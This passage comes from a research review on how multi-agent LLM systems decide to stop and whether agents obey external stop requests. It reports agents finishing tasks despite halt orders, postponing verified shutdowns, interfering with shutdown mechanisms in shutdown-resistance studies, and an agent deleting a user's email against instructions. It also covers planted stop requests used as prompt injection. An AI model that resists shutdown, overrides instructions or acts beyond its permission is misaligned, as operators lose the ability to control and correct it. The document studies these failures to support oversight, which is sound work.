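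For AG2, the researchers created a team of three agents. A solver reasons about the problem without tools, a coder writes and runs Python, and a verifier reviews the discussion and either confirms the answer or asks for more debate. Only the verifier can end the run. They tested this team on 200 school mathematics problems, six times with each of two models. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

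| AG2 team | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Rewritten instructions | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Only the verifier can end the run | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Giving the verifier control over the ending made no significant difference with GPT-4 (*p* = 0.4, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time), but it produced a significant gain with GPT-4o (*p* = 0.03). The rewritten instructions, which included a section on verifying the answer, did as well or better with both models and were much easier to make. On this evidence, having some agent check the answer matters more than giving one particular agent the power to stop.

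### Did the repairs reduce late stops?

The researchers also counted failure labels before and after the repairs. They write that both changes reduced failures, but their chart for AG2 shows this only for the new structure. The last column gives the late-stop label as a share of all labels.

| AG2 team | All failure labels | Unaware of termination conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,622 | 134 | 8.3% |
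| Rewritten instructions | 1,818 | 165 | 9.1% |
| Only the verifier can end the run | 462 | 40 | 8.7% |

With the rewritten instructions, AG2's accuracy rose by about five points with either model, but the label for late stops appeared 23% more often. The instructions may have caused both changes, because they ask the agents to verify the answer, which keeps the team talking after one of them has found it. The extra checking catches mistakes, but when the answer is already correct, an annotator may label it a late stop. If so, some of these late stops came from checking that improved accuracy, and removing them would lower the score. The study did not test this explanation.

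The fall in late-stop labels from 134 to 40 is weak evidence that giving the verifier control of the ending improves stopping. Late-stop labels fell by 70%, but all labels fell by 72%, so the late-stop share hardly changed. A repair that specifically improved stopping should have lowered that share. The cause was probably broader, such as shorter conversations, which give an annotator less to find fault with. Since these are counts, a smaller number of traces would also lower them.

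In ChatDev, 12 of the 14 failure modes had nearly the same count in all three versions, even though the number of solved tasks rose from 8 to 13. After the structural change, 19 tasks failed, compared with 24 before. If a mode occurred only in failed runs, and at the same rate before and after the change, its count would fall by about a fifth, for example from 10 traces to 8. The count would fall by less if the mode also occurred in successful runs. An accurate annotator might therefore report nearly flat counts, so they are only weak evidence that the annotator overlooked real changes.

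Tests of other model judges give better grounds for doubt. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) labels errors in the reasoning of compressed models, which store their numbers at lower precision to save memory. Two people agreed almost perfectly on the labels (kappa 0.906). Two language models labelled the same 600 outputs and agreed on 71.3% of them overall, but on only 7.7% for "overcounting", the listed error closest to a late stop, in which a model keeps computing unnecessarily after reaching the right answer. These judges read one model's reasoning, not the traces of a team, but the result suggests that late stops may be especially hard for a model to label.

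Such comparisons also need care. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), model judges at first seemed to assign labels 1.81 times as often as they should. The factor fell to 1.17 when the researchers removed a single round of two problems whose translations were missing a clause. The paper also notes that two raters can disagree about individual items and still produce similar totals, so poor agreement alone does not make a comparison of totals worthless.

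The number of tasks solved is more reliable evidence about MAST's repairs than the labels are. It suggests that the repairs probably helped, but it doesn't measure whether the agent teams got better at stopping. Annotators could check that by labelling traces from before and after the repairs without knowing which were which.

### Hard limits

A hard limit on turns stops an agent without relying on the model's judgement. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested such limits on agents repairing bugs in real software. They first let three models run without restriction, then set the limit at the 75th percentile of the turns used in those runs. The harness also reminded the agent how many turns it had left. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, depending on the model, with little effect on the share of bugs repaired.

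By definition, a quarter of the unrestricted runs had been longer than the new limit. Since the agents still repaired about as many bugs, probably either most of those long runs had been failing anyway or the reminders had led agents to work more directly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Gao and Peng also tried a smaller limit that the harness extended when an agent needed more turns. This saved a further 12% to 24% and kept the success rate about the same or better.

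A hard limit ends the run but doesn't change how the agent decides when to stop, so a coding agent that reruns a passing test until it hits the cap will do the same on later runs. When a limit errs, it most often stops a long but productive task too early, and lowering the cap to save money makes this more common. A limit can also fail to stop a runaway loop if it doesn't cover that loop, as in the projects that Hou and colleagues scanned.

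### Repetition detectors

A repetition detector looks for signs that a run is stuck in a loop. The simplest version reacts when the same tool call, with the same inputs, has occurred several times recently. This would catch a coder that keeps opening the same file but miss a coder and a reviewer that thank each other in new words each time. It could also wrongly flag a coder that reruns the same test after every edit.

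A detector can avoid mistaking repeated test commands for a loop by also comparing their results, since a new result means that something has changed. To catch reworded messages, it can turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the lists are. But messages about the same subject tend to be similar even when the work is advancing, so this method can flag a loop when there is none.

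George and colleagues, whose stock-market assistant had wasteful cycles in 57 of 1,575 runs, tested both approaches. They scored each with F1, which combines precision and recall:

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Detecting cycles from the sequence of calls alone gave an F1 of 0.08, and detecting them from similarity of meaning alone gave 0.28. Combining the two gave 0.72, with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.86. That corresponds to about 79 alarms, of which 49 were correct and 30 were false, and eight missed cycles.

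If the harness ended every run that set off an alarm, it would cut off about three runs without a wasteful cycle for every five with one. The ratio would be worse in an application where loops are rarer. George and colleagues' detector raised a false alarm in about 2% of the runs without a cycle. If it performed equally well where only one run in 200 had a cycle, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

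Jha and colleagues found that successful runs often contain repeated steps too, so it makes more sense for the harness to warn the agent before stopping it. After the third identical call, the harness could add to the record, "You have run this command three times and the result has not changed." A false alarm then adds only one message. The agent may ignore the warning, so the harness still needs a limit at which it stops the run.

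### Checks on progress

A progress check tests whether the work is getting closer to its goal, which a repeated-call detector can't do. It can stop an agent that keeps changing things without improving them, and it can keep an agent from submitting unfinished work.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that builds such checks from an agent's own past failures. Language models read traces from one system and draw up a short list of the ways it fails. Four model annotators then label new traces with the list, and AdaMAST revises it until they agree well enough. Lists made for six subject areas shared on average only 14% of their entries, which suggests that a general list such as MAST's leaves out much of what goes wrong in any one system.

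The agent receives the list and checks its recent work against it at certain points, such as after a tool call or when a subagent finishes, and always before it submits its result. If a check finds a problem, the agent has at most three attempts to repair it. If problems remain after that, the agent must report them and may not claim success. The final check guards against stopping too early, and the limit on repairs keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop of checking and repairing.

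The researchers tested this on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. SWE-agent solved 60% when it reflected on its mistakes in free text, 68% with MAST's fixed list and 70% with its own list. The two list results differ by one bug, so most of the gain seems to come from having any structured list to check against. In a separate test, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 64.0% to 70.7%. These figures measure solved bugs, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better stopping.

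In AdaMAST the agent reviews its own trace. This avoids calls to a separate judge, but the agent may be too generous, as Anthropic's engineer saw when agents assessed their own work. The paper also acknowledges that agreement among four model annotators does not prove that a list is correct. A progress check therefore tends to fail by approving work that has the same flaw as the agent's reasoning.

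Developers can have ordinary code, rather than the model, decide when an agent stops. In a blog post with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) advise developers to put exit conditions in code and to require evidence from outside the model. For example, an agent that repairs a cloud service could close an incident only once the alert had cleared. Jha and colleagues built a system this way. The model examines small pieces of evidence, while ordinary code keeps track of the investigation and decides when it is over.

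They say that the design eliminates two of MAST's three groups of failures. That claim goes further than their evidence. Their system changes much more than the stopping rule, so its results can't isolate the effect of a coded exit. A coded decision can also be wrong. For example, an alert may clear because the monitoring program has crashed. For a research report, there may be no outside signal to check. Coded exits suit work with a result that a program can test, but they miss any problem the test doesn't cover.

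### Showing the agent its budget

An agent can plan its remaining work better if the harness reports how much of a limit the agent has used, for example by adding "8 of 20 searches used" after each tool result. Without this, an agent with a cap of 20 searches may start a broad survey at search 19 or give up at search 4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied tool-call budgets for web-research agents in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Allowing the agents more tool calls soon stopped improving their results, because they did not take the larger allowance into account. When a small add-on showed them how much of their budget they had used and how much remained, they reached similar accuracy with about 40% fewer searches and about 31% lower cost.

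Showing an agent its budget gives it a reason to stop that is unrelated to the task, which tends to make it stop too early or too late. An agent near its limit may wrap up work it could have finished, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it believed it was near the end of its context window. Another might treat the budget as an amount it should spend and keep searching after it has the answer. In a team, the budget shown to each agent should also cover the whole team. If the planner, the coder and the reviewer each see only their own 20 turns, none of them can tell that the user is paying for 60.

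### Training or telling an agent to give up

The remaining approach changes how the agent itself decides to leave a run. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Runaway Is Ashamed, But Helpful* with four models in five simulated environments, where agents often repeated useless commands until they ran out of steps. One version instructed the agent to exit when it judged that it could make no further progress. Another used a separate check after each stretch of work to decide whether to halt.

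The researchers measured both the steps saved and the progress lost when an agent left too soon, so their results cover late and early stops. Both versions saved many steps and lost only a little progress. They also passed the abandoned tasks to a stronger agent, which solved more tasks within the same total number of steps. Exiting was therefore useful even on tasks that the first agent couldn't do, because it freed steps for one that could.

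Training can build a similar habit into the model. In *Acting Less Is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. They gave correct answers a larger reward when the model had made fewer tool calls. On question-answering tasks, the trained models made up to about 70% fewer calls with similar accuracy.

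Training may teach the model to stop early in general, because it can't always tell a hopeless search from a slow one. A model rewarded for making few calls might answer from memory when it should look something up, and this would be hard to notice on questions it can answer correctly without looking anything up. The coder in the web-shop team might likewise learn that one test run is usually enough and skip the one with the empty date. Both studies used single agents on fairly short tasks, so they don't show that a trained habit would carry over to a team, where each member sees only part of the work.

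### Combining the remedies

Because these methods make different errors, a developer can arrange them so that the milder methods act first. In the web-shop team, the harness could require the reviewer's approval and a set of passing tests, including one with an empty date, before accepting the planner's claim that the work is finished. If the coder repeated a call three times with the same result, the harness would point out the repetition. At turn 20, the harness would check whether any test that had failed at turn 10 now passed. If so, the team would get another ten turns, up to a maximum of 40. A run that ended at the limit would return a list of unfinished work instead of a polished report.

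The numbers in this design are only examples, and nobody has measured this combination. A developer who adopts it should evaluate each part separately, because ChatDev's results do not separate the effect of the closing rule from that of the new tester. The tests also have to cover the whole request, or the run could still end with part of it missing.

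## Do working agents obey a stop that comes from outside?

The remedies so far help a team of agents judge when its own work is done. A stop from outside doesn't depend on that judgement. If it is sent as a message, the run ends only if the model complies. If it is applied to the harness, the harness has to halt any work already under way, and many harnesses don't.

### A halt during a server check

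Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how agents respond to a stop message in the middle of a job. Each agent had to report a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, working over SSH, the standard way to run commands on a remote computer. This takes about four commands. After the first or second, the agent received a message telling any automated agent to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

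In 20 runs, Munirathinam added the halt to the output of the agent's command, where a server could put it without access to the harness. In another 20, the same text arrived as a message in the conversation. Half the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and half used GPT-4o-mini. A run counted as stopped only if the agent issued no further commands.

None of the 40 runs stopped when told to halt. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the check. No agent mentioned the halt when it appeared in the tool output. All 20 agents that received it as a message acknowledged it but finished the check anyway, typically mentioning the halt only at the end.

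Munirathinam then repeated the tool-output version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%) and mentioned the halt in 19. Gemini completed the check every time when there was no halt, so it wasn't just finishing early. GPT-4o-mini, tested again alongside it, didn't stop in any of its 20 runs.

In another experiment, the agent saw a notice at login saying that automated agents may not use the server. It had not yet done any work, so it had nothing to lose by obeying. The table compares this refusal with the halt in tool output. The GPT-4o-mini figures are totals for both rounds.

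| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | not tested |

Llama, an open-weights model from Meta, registered the notice in only three of its 20 runs and often produced broken output, so its results are weak evidence about obedience. Among the others, the model that withdrew least often at login was the only one that stopped mid-task. An operator therefore can't predict from an agent's behaviour at login how it will respond to a later halt.

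Other instructions could also affect whether an agent obeyed the notice. In a smaller test, the agent was told in its instructions that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code still withdrew. Going ahead is arguably right if the owner did give permission, so a failure to obey can reflect a judgement about who has authority.

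These are small experiments by one author. With no stops in 40 runs, the true stopping rate could still be as high as about 9%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the agents worked alone on a short, harmless task. Munirathinam also points out that an agent that runs two more read-only commands and then reports the halt may be winding down, but the measure counts this as defiance.

A halt instruction in tool output also resembles a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. Developers train models to ignore prompt injections, so an agent that ignores the halt may be behaving as its developer intended. This explanation is weaker for the runs in which the halt came as a message and the agents acknowledged it.

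### Newer models, and requests they can verify

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on a much larger scale. They cut off records of agents at work at random points, inserted a stop request and observed what the model did next. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They used 50 tasks from each source, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it, which gave 63,000 tests across all seven models.

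The agents could also check where a request came from. Their instructions named a trusted operator and offered four replies: stop, postpone, refuse, or verify the request's digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under these conditions, agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The failure rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

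In earlier runs, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text, with no trusted operator or signature. They also hid stop requests in files and database results that the agent read during its task. The agent should keep working despite these. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
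|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every plain request to stop, but anyone who could write to a file it was reading could usually stop it too. Fable 5 was hard to fool with fake requests, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. A high rate of obedience is therefore desirable only if the agent can tell who is asking.

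Fable 5's failures disappeared when it could verify the stop request by its signature, which suggests that doubt about the source had caused them. But the new instructions also told the agent in advance that a stop request might come and how to answer it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Some agents carried on even after the harness had confirmed the signature, which accounted for 61% of the failures on SWE-chat. Kimi K3 verified one shutdown request and then postponed it, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-bench the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end, where agents more often claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the same span, largely because it stopped describing the request as suspicious. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort these stated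 reasons, and they caution that the reasons may not be what drove the behaviour.

The wording of the request mattered as well. In the plain-text runs, the request agents ignored most often was a warning that they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop at once (31.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench). In one case Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An order from a human overseer failed only 3.1% of the time. In 77% of failures, the agent continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watches only for refusals will miss most failures.

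These tests recorded only the agent's response to a single request, with task commands blocked. A "stop" reply didn't shut down any process, and the agents had no chance to interfere with the stop mechanism. On the two benchmarks, Biyani and colleagues' judge models easily recognised the transcripts as tests, so agents may behave differently in real use. Even so, all but one of the newer models obeyed more than 70% of plain requests on Terminal-Bench, and every newer model obeyed at least 84% on SWE-bench. Munirathinam's 0 of 40 seems specific to two older models and one kind of notice, since other models do stop.

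Experiments in 2025 found that some leading models resisted shutdown when it would leave a task unfinished. In a July 2025 post, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested that the cause might be ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise notes some evidence that clearer instructions weaken the results, and suggests that most of the findings for twelve of the thirteen models might count against widespread resistance. The signature tests partly support the ambiguity explanation, since most failures disappeared when agents had no doubt about who was asking and were told how to respond. The failures that followed a confirmed signature are harder to explain this way.

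### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an OpenClaw agent had ignored her orders to stop. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, in a reply reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

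The agent then began clearing the inbox. Willison (2026) describes on his blog a screenshot that includes a command labelled "Nuclear option", meant to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* reports that the stop messages from Meta's AI Alignment director were "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that commenters told her OpenClaw's own code recognises a plain "stop". If they were right, the harness would have ended the run on that word alone but treated her longer messages as ordinary conversation. AutoGen's search for a closing phrase has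 the opposite problem, because it can end a run when a message contains the phrase but isn't meant as a stop.

The model may not have seen Yue's messages in time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes what a harness can do with a message that arrives during a run: hold it until the agent has finished, add it at the next step, or refuse it because the run is closing. If OpenClaw held Yue's messages, the model did not disobey them, but the public accounts don't establish whether OpenClaw held them.

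When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This answer doesn't help much, because her question had just restated the instruction, and a model that has lost part of its record can still produce a fluent apology. The evidence consists of Yue's account and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the event as something she reported. The case shows that an operator may need a way to stop an agent from outside the chat.

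### When the harness enforces the stop

Munirathinam also had the harness stop the agents. A small piece of code read every tool result and ended the loop as soon as the halt signal appeared, without calling the model again. This stopped all 120 runs on a simulated task with six models. When the models decided for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and 20 of those 28 were runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents that carried on made 195 more tool calls in total.

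The score of 120 follows from the design, as Munirathinam acknowledges, because the code always ends the loop when it receives the signal. It is more useful to know that the code worked with six real models and never triggered in the 60 runs without a halt. But the code reacts to text in a tool result, so an attacker who can put the signal there can stop the agent, whatever the model would have done. Requiring the signal to be signed would close that gap.

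Ending the loop also does not stop a tool that is already running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks to see whether an action could still take effect while a run was waiting for a person's approval, after someone had cancelled it, or after it had timed out. The tests used small scripted programs without a language model, so that the results reflect the frameworks alone.

| Framework | During an approval pause | After cancellation | After a timeout |
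|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | yes | no |
| CrewAI | has no such pause | yes | yes, before the error appears |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes |

The failures during an approval pause come from other actions that the agent requests at the same time as the paused one. Suppose the coder asks in one turn to replace the live sales report, which needs the shop owner's approval, and to email the staff about the new version, which doesn't. The framework pauses the replacement but sends the email. If the owner then says no, the staff have already read about a new version that didn't go live.

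Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still take effect during a pause. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request did, and none of the 694 that came later did. The pause therefore works only from the end of the current step.

Cancellation fails when a tool is an ordinary function running on a separate thread, because Python can't interrupt it. The harness reports the cancellation, but the function runs to its end. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands control back to the harness, but in the JavaScript version of LangGraph even that kind of tool kept running. The OpenAI SDK avoids one form of the problem by refusing to set a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt.

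It is less clear how often this matters in practice. On tasks written to provoke the approval fault, GPT-4o combined a sensitive action with another call in 14% of runs, and in live tests an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault was not triggered. A developer could run such a system for months before a rejected request revealed the fault.

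Joshi built a desktop harness, Crewroom, and found the cancellation fault in it. In a mode that runs one request and exits, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command from the keyboard. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and took effect in all three attempts. The harness then exited with the code that normally means success. A command with a three-second limit also kept running after the harness reported a timeout.

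Three attempts in one harness would be thin evidence by themselves, but Khan found actions taking effect after cancellation in all six frameworks. The false report may also lead an operator or a model to send a payment again, believing it was aborted. Joshi recommends killing the command together with every process it started, and recording the result as unknown if the harness can't tell whether the action went through. The harness should also check for a stop before each tool call and each model call. If it checks only once per step, another tool can start between checks. It should also withdraw open approval requests, because a late click on "Allow" may run an action after the stop.

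Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that an agent's actions must pass through before they reach the outside world. It holds actions during an approval pause, drops rejected ones and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked all the faults Khan had measured in the six frameworks and took about a millisecond per write. SoundGate controls only the actions that pass through it, so a tool that writes directly to a shared folder could bypass it.

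### Stopping a team

Munirathinam and Biyani and colleagues sent their stop requests to single agents, so their rates can't be applied to teams. In a team, the planner may comply while the coder, which already has its assignment, keeps editing files.

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that can stop subagents without their cooperation. Its orchestrator, a model, can cancel a subtask that is looping or has gone off course by listing the subtask's number. The surrounding program then kills the process and records a "cancelled" marker in place of the result. But subtasks that were waiting for that result can then proceed, and the marker may end up in the final answer unless the orchestrator also removes their dependency on the cancelled subtask.

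Killing the right process is not enough if other agents have already used its output. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Airlock* with a small smart-home service. A planner wrote a schedule for the devices, an assistant read it and controlled a lamp at users' request, and a separate agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule, raised an alert either before or after the assistant had read it, and compared several ways of responding.

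When the alert came early, blocking the planner's output prevented all faulty lamp commands, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the planner changed nothing. Because the assistant already had the bad entry in its memory, it issued 13 faulty commands, as many as when nobody intervened. Stopping the whole affected team prevented these commands but shut down the assistant. Blocking all device commands also prevented them, but it blocked the third agent's commands too, although that agent had made no errors.

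Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues propose, records which agent has read which output. After an alert, it traces the faulty output forward through these records and pauses only the work that the fault has reached. In the late-alert case, its default setting let no faulty commands through and left the third agent running, but the assistant gave no correct answers, so it did no better there than stopping the affected team. In their wider tests, it preserved between 68 and 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than other methods that let nothing through. These figures come from the system's designers and assume that the alert names the right output and the agents don't try to evade the controls.

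Airlock also has to act in time. The next faulty lamp command typically came about seven seconds after the late alert, and the slowest stop orders took more than two seconds to reach the busiest machine. In its more selective mode, Airlock therefore blocks more work than necessary at first, then releases the safe work once every machine has confirmed.

### Where a stop can act

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that a stop at one point may leave an agent system running elsewhere, because control is divided among many parties, and that the system itself may find a way around the stop. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop at each point where an agent system can be halted, along with emergency powers to order the operators of the underlying infrastructure to halt it.

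The controls in the studies above act at several such sites, and each has a gap that another can cover.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | The run, if the model complies | Everything, if it doesn't |
| The harness's loop | Further model and tool calls | A command already running, or a background script |
| The process on the machine | The running command | Other machines, and requests already sent to outside services |
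| A gate in front of actions | Emails, payments and changes that pass through it | Model calls and their cost, and any action that avoids the gate |
| Passwords, access keys or the network connection | Access to outside services | Work on the local machine |

In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Ash left background scripts running, which shows why the second and third rows need separate controls. The safest order for the web-shop team is to close the gate first, so that nothing more reaches customers, then end the loops of all three agents, and then kill any remaining processes.

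Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system and bring it to a safe state, but it doesn't specify who may do so or what counts as safe. Perez also examined about 1,200 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. In incidents with agents where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means to carry it out. Two language models coded the incidents, so the percentages are as uncertain as other model-made labels.

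None of the seven binding requirements fully specifies when operation may resume, and a restart can undo a stop. Joshi notes that if a harness keeps its record of an interrupted run after a deliberate stop, the next launch may resume work the person had ended. Something similar happened on a larger scale at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Zhan and colleagues, agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used shared credentials to build a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the storage that held the board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another one, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

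## Do failures to finish predict failures to obey a stop?

Agents fail to stop on time often enough for developers to measure the rate, but operators seldom have to order a running agent to stop. If the agents that run too long were also the ones that ignore stop orders, developers could use ordinary traces to predict which agents will be hard to stop.

Obeying a stop is part of a broader property that researchers call *corrigibility*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, takes its definition from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues also wanted such an agent not to deceive people, and to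 preserve and repair safety measures such as a shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and that it not try to prevent or cause the press.

Stop compliance covers only whether an agent shuts down when asked. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request would score as fully compliant in their test.

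*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people entitled to direct it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even if it is malicious. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's readiness to obey planted stop requests was a fault.

### Noticing, judging and acting

A stop message ends a run only if the agent notices it, judges that it applies, and stops issuing commands. The OpenAI agents that Munirathinam tested, for example, acknowledged a halt sent as a message but still finished the server check.

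To judge whether a stop applies, the agent has to decide whether the sender has authority, whether the order concerns this task and whether it takes effect now. Acting on the stop is the simplest part, but it allows some latitude. Under Munirathinam's standard for halt messages, an agent may complete the smallest step that leaves the system safe, such as closing a half-written file, but may not continue because its task is unfinished.

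Biyani and colleagues used a model to sort the reasons agents gave for not stopping. The table matches each reason to a step and gives its percentage of the failures in each set of tasks. The figures come from the tests where agents could verify the request.

| Stated reason | Step that failed | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | Judging | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
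| The request sets a deadline | Judging | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The task comes first | Acting | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | Acting | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but replies "postpone" | Acting | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| None given | Unclear | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | Unclear | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

This matching of reasons to faults is approximate. For example, an agent that puts the task first may have judged that the stop order doesn't outrank it, which would be a failure of judgement. But the reasons vary enough that one fault is unlikely to explain every ignored stop.

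An agent that finishes on time goes through the same steps. The coder in the web-shop team has to notice that the tests pass, judge that this completes its assignment, and end its turn. Whether finishing late predicts disobeying a stop depends on whether agents fail at the same step, and for the same reason, in both cases.

### Unfinished work as a common cause

If the coder treats any remaining work as a reason to continue, it will start tidying the layout once the date filter works, because it can always find something to improve. When the shop owner writes "stop now", it will weigh that order against the work it still sees. The same disposition would then cause it both to continue after finishing the task and to disobey the order.

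Several researchers lean towards this explanation. Munirathinam concludes that the drive to complete the task outweighed the halt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, attribute incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face to a side effect of training agents to complete tasks. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks. They ran more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on a simple task and learned partway through that their machine would shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

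The models may have had ordinary reasons for resisting shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a July 2025 post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test. The model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting when the prompt gave priority to allowing the shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a post about the original experiment, clearer instructions also reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Gemini seems to have misjudged which goal took priority. The OpenAI models' failures are harder to explain that way, because the strictest prompt explicitly put the shutdown above any other instruction.

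Researchers can also vary the pressure to finish. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a written rule. One task was to shrink a data store below a size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem instead.

In half of the runs without a user, the harness instructed the agent not to leave the task unfinished and prompted it to continue, up to six times, if it tried to stop before reaching the goal. This raised the share of runs that broke the rule from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models, and from zero to 27.1% for the one commercial model. When the researchers added simulated users to the runs with these prompts, the three open models broke the rule in 65.3% of runs with a user who told the agent to handle it and expressed trust,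 and in 41.7% of runs with a user who asked the agent to justify its last action.

This is good evidence that pressure to finish can make an agent override a constraint. However, the constraint was a rule in a document, not an order to stop. The "keep going" messages were also instructions, so some of these agents may have been obeying their latest instruction rather than ignoring the operator.

One result from Biyani and colleagues fits the common cause better. In all three sets of tasks, the request that agents ignored least, out of six, said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. On SWE-chat, agents failed to stop for 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of those that simply said to stop. An agent that continues because work is unfinished should stop more readily when the task is cancelled, since nothing is left worth finishing. But agents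 failed to stop for only 0.4% of orders from a human overseer, and in the plain-text runs they obeyed those orders most often, so authority may matter as much as the value of the remaining work.

### When one agent's message restarts another

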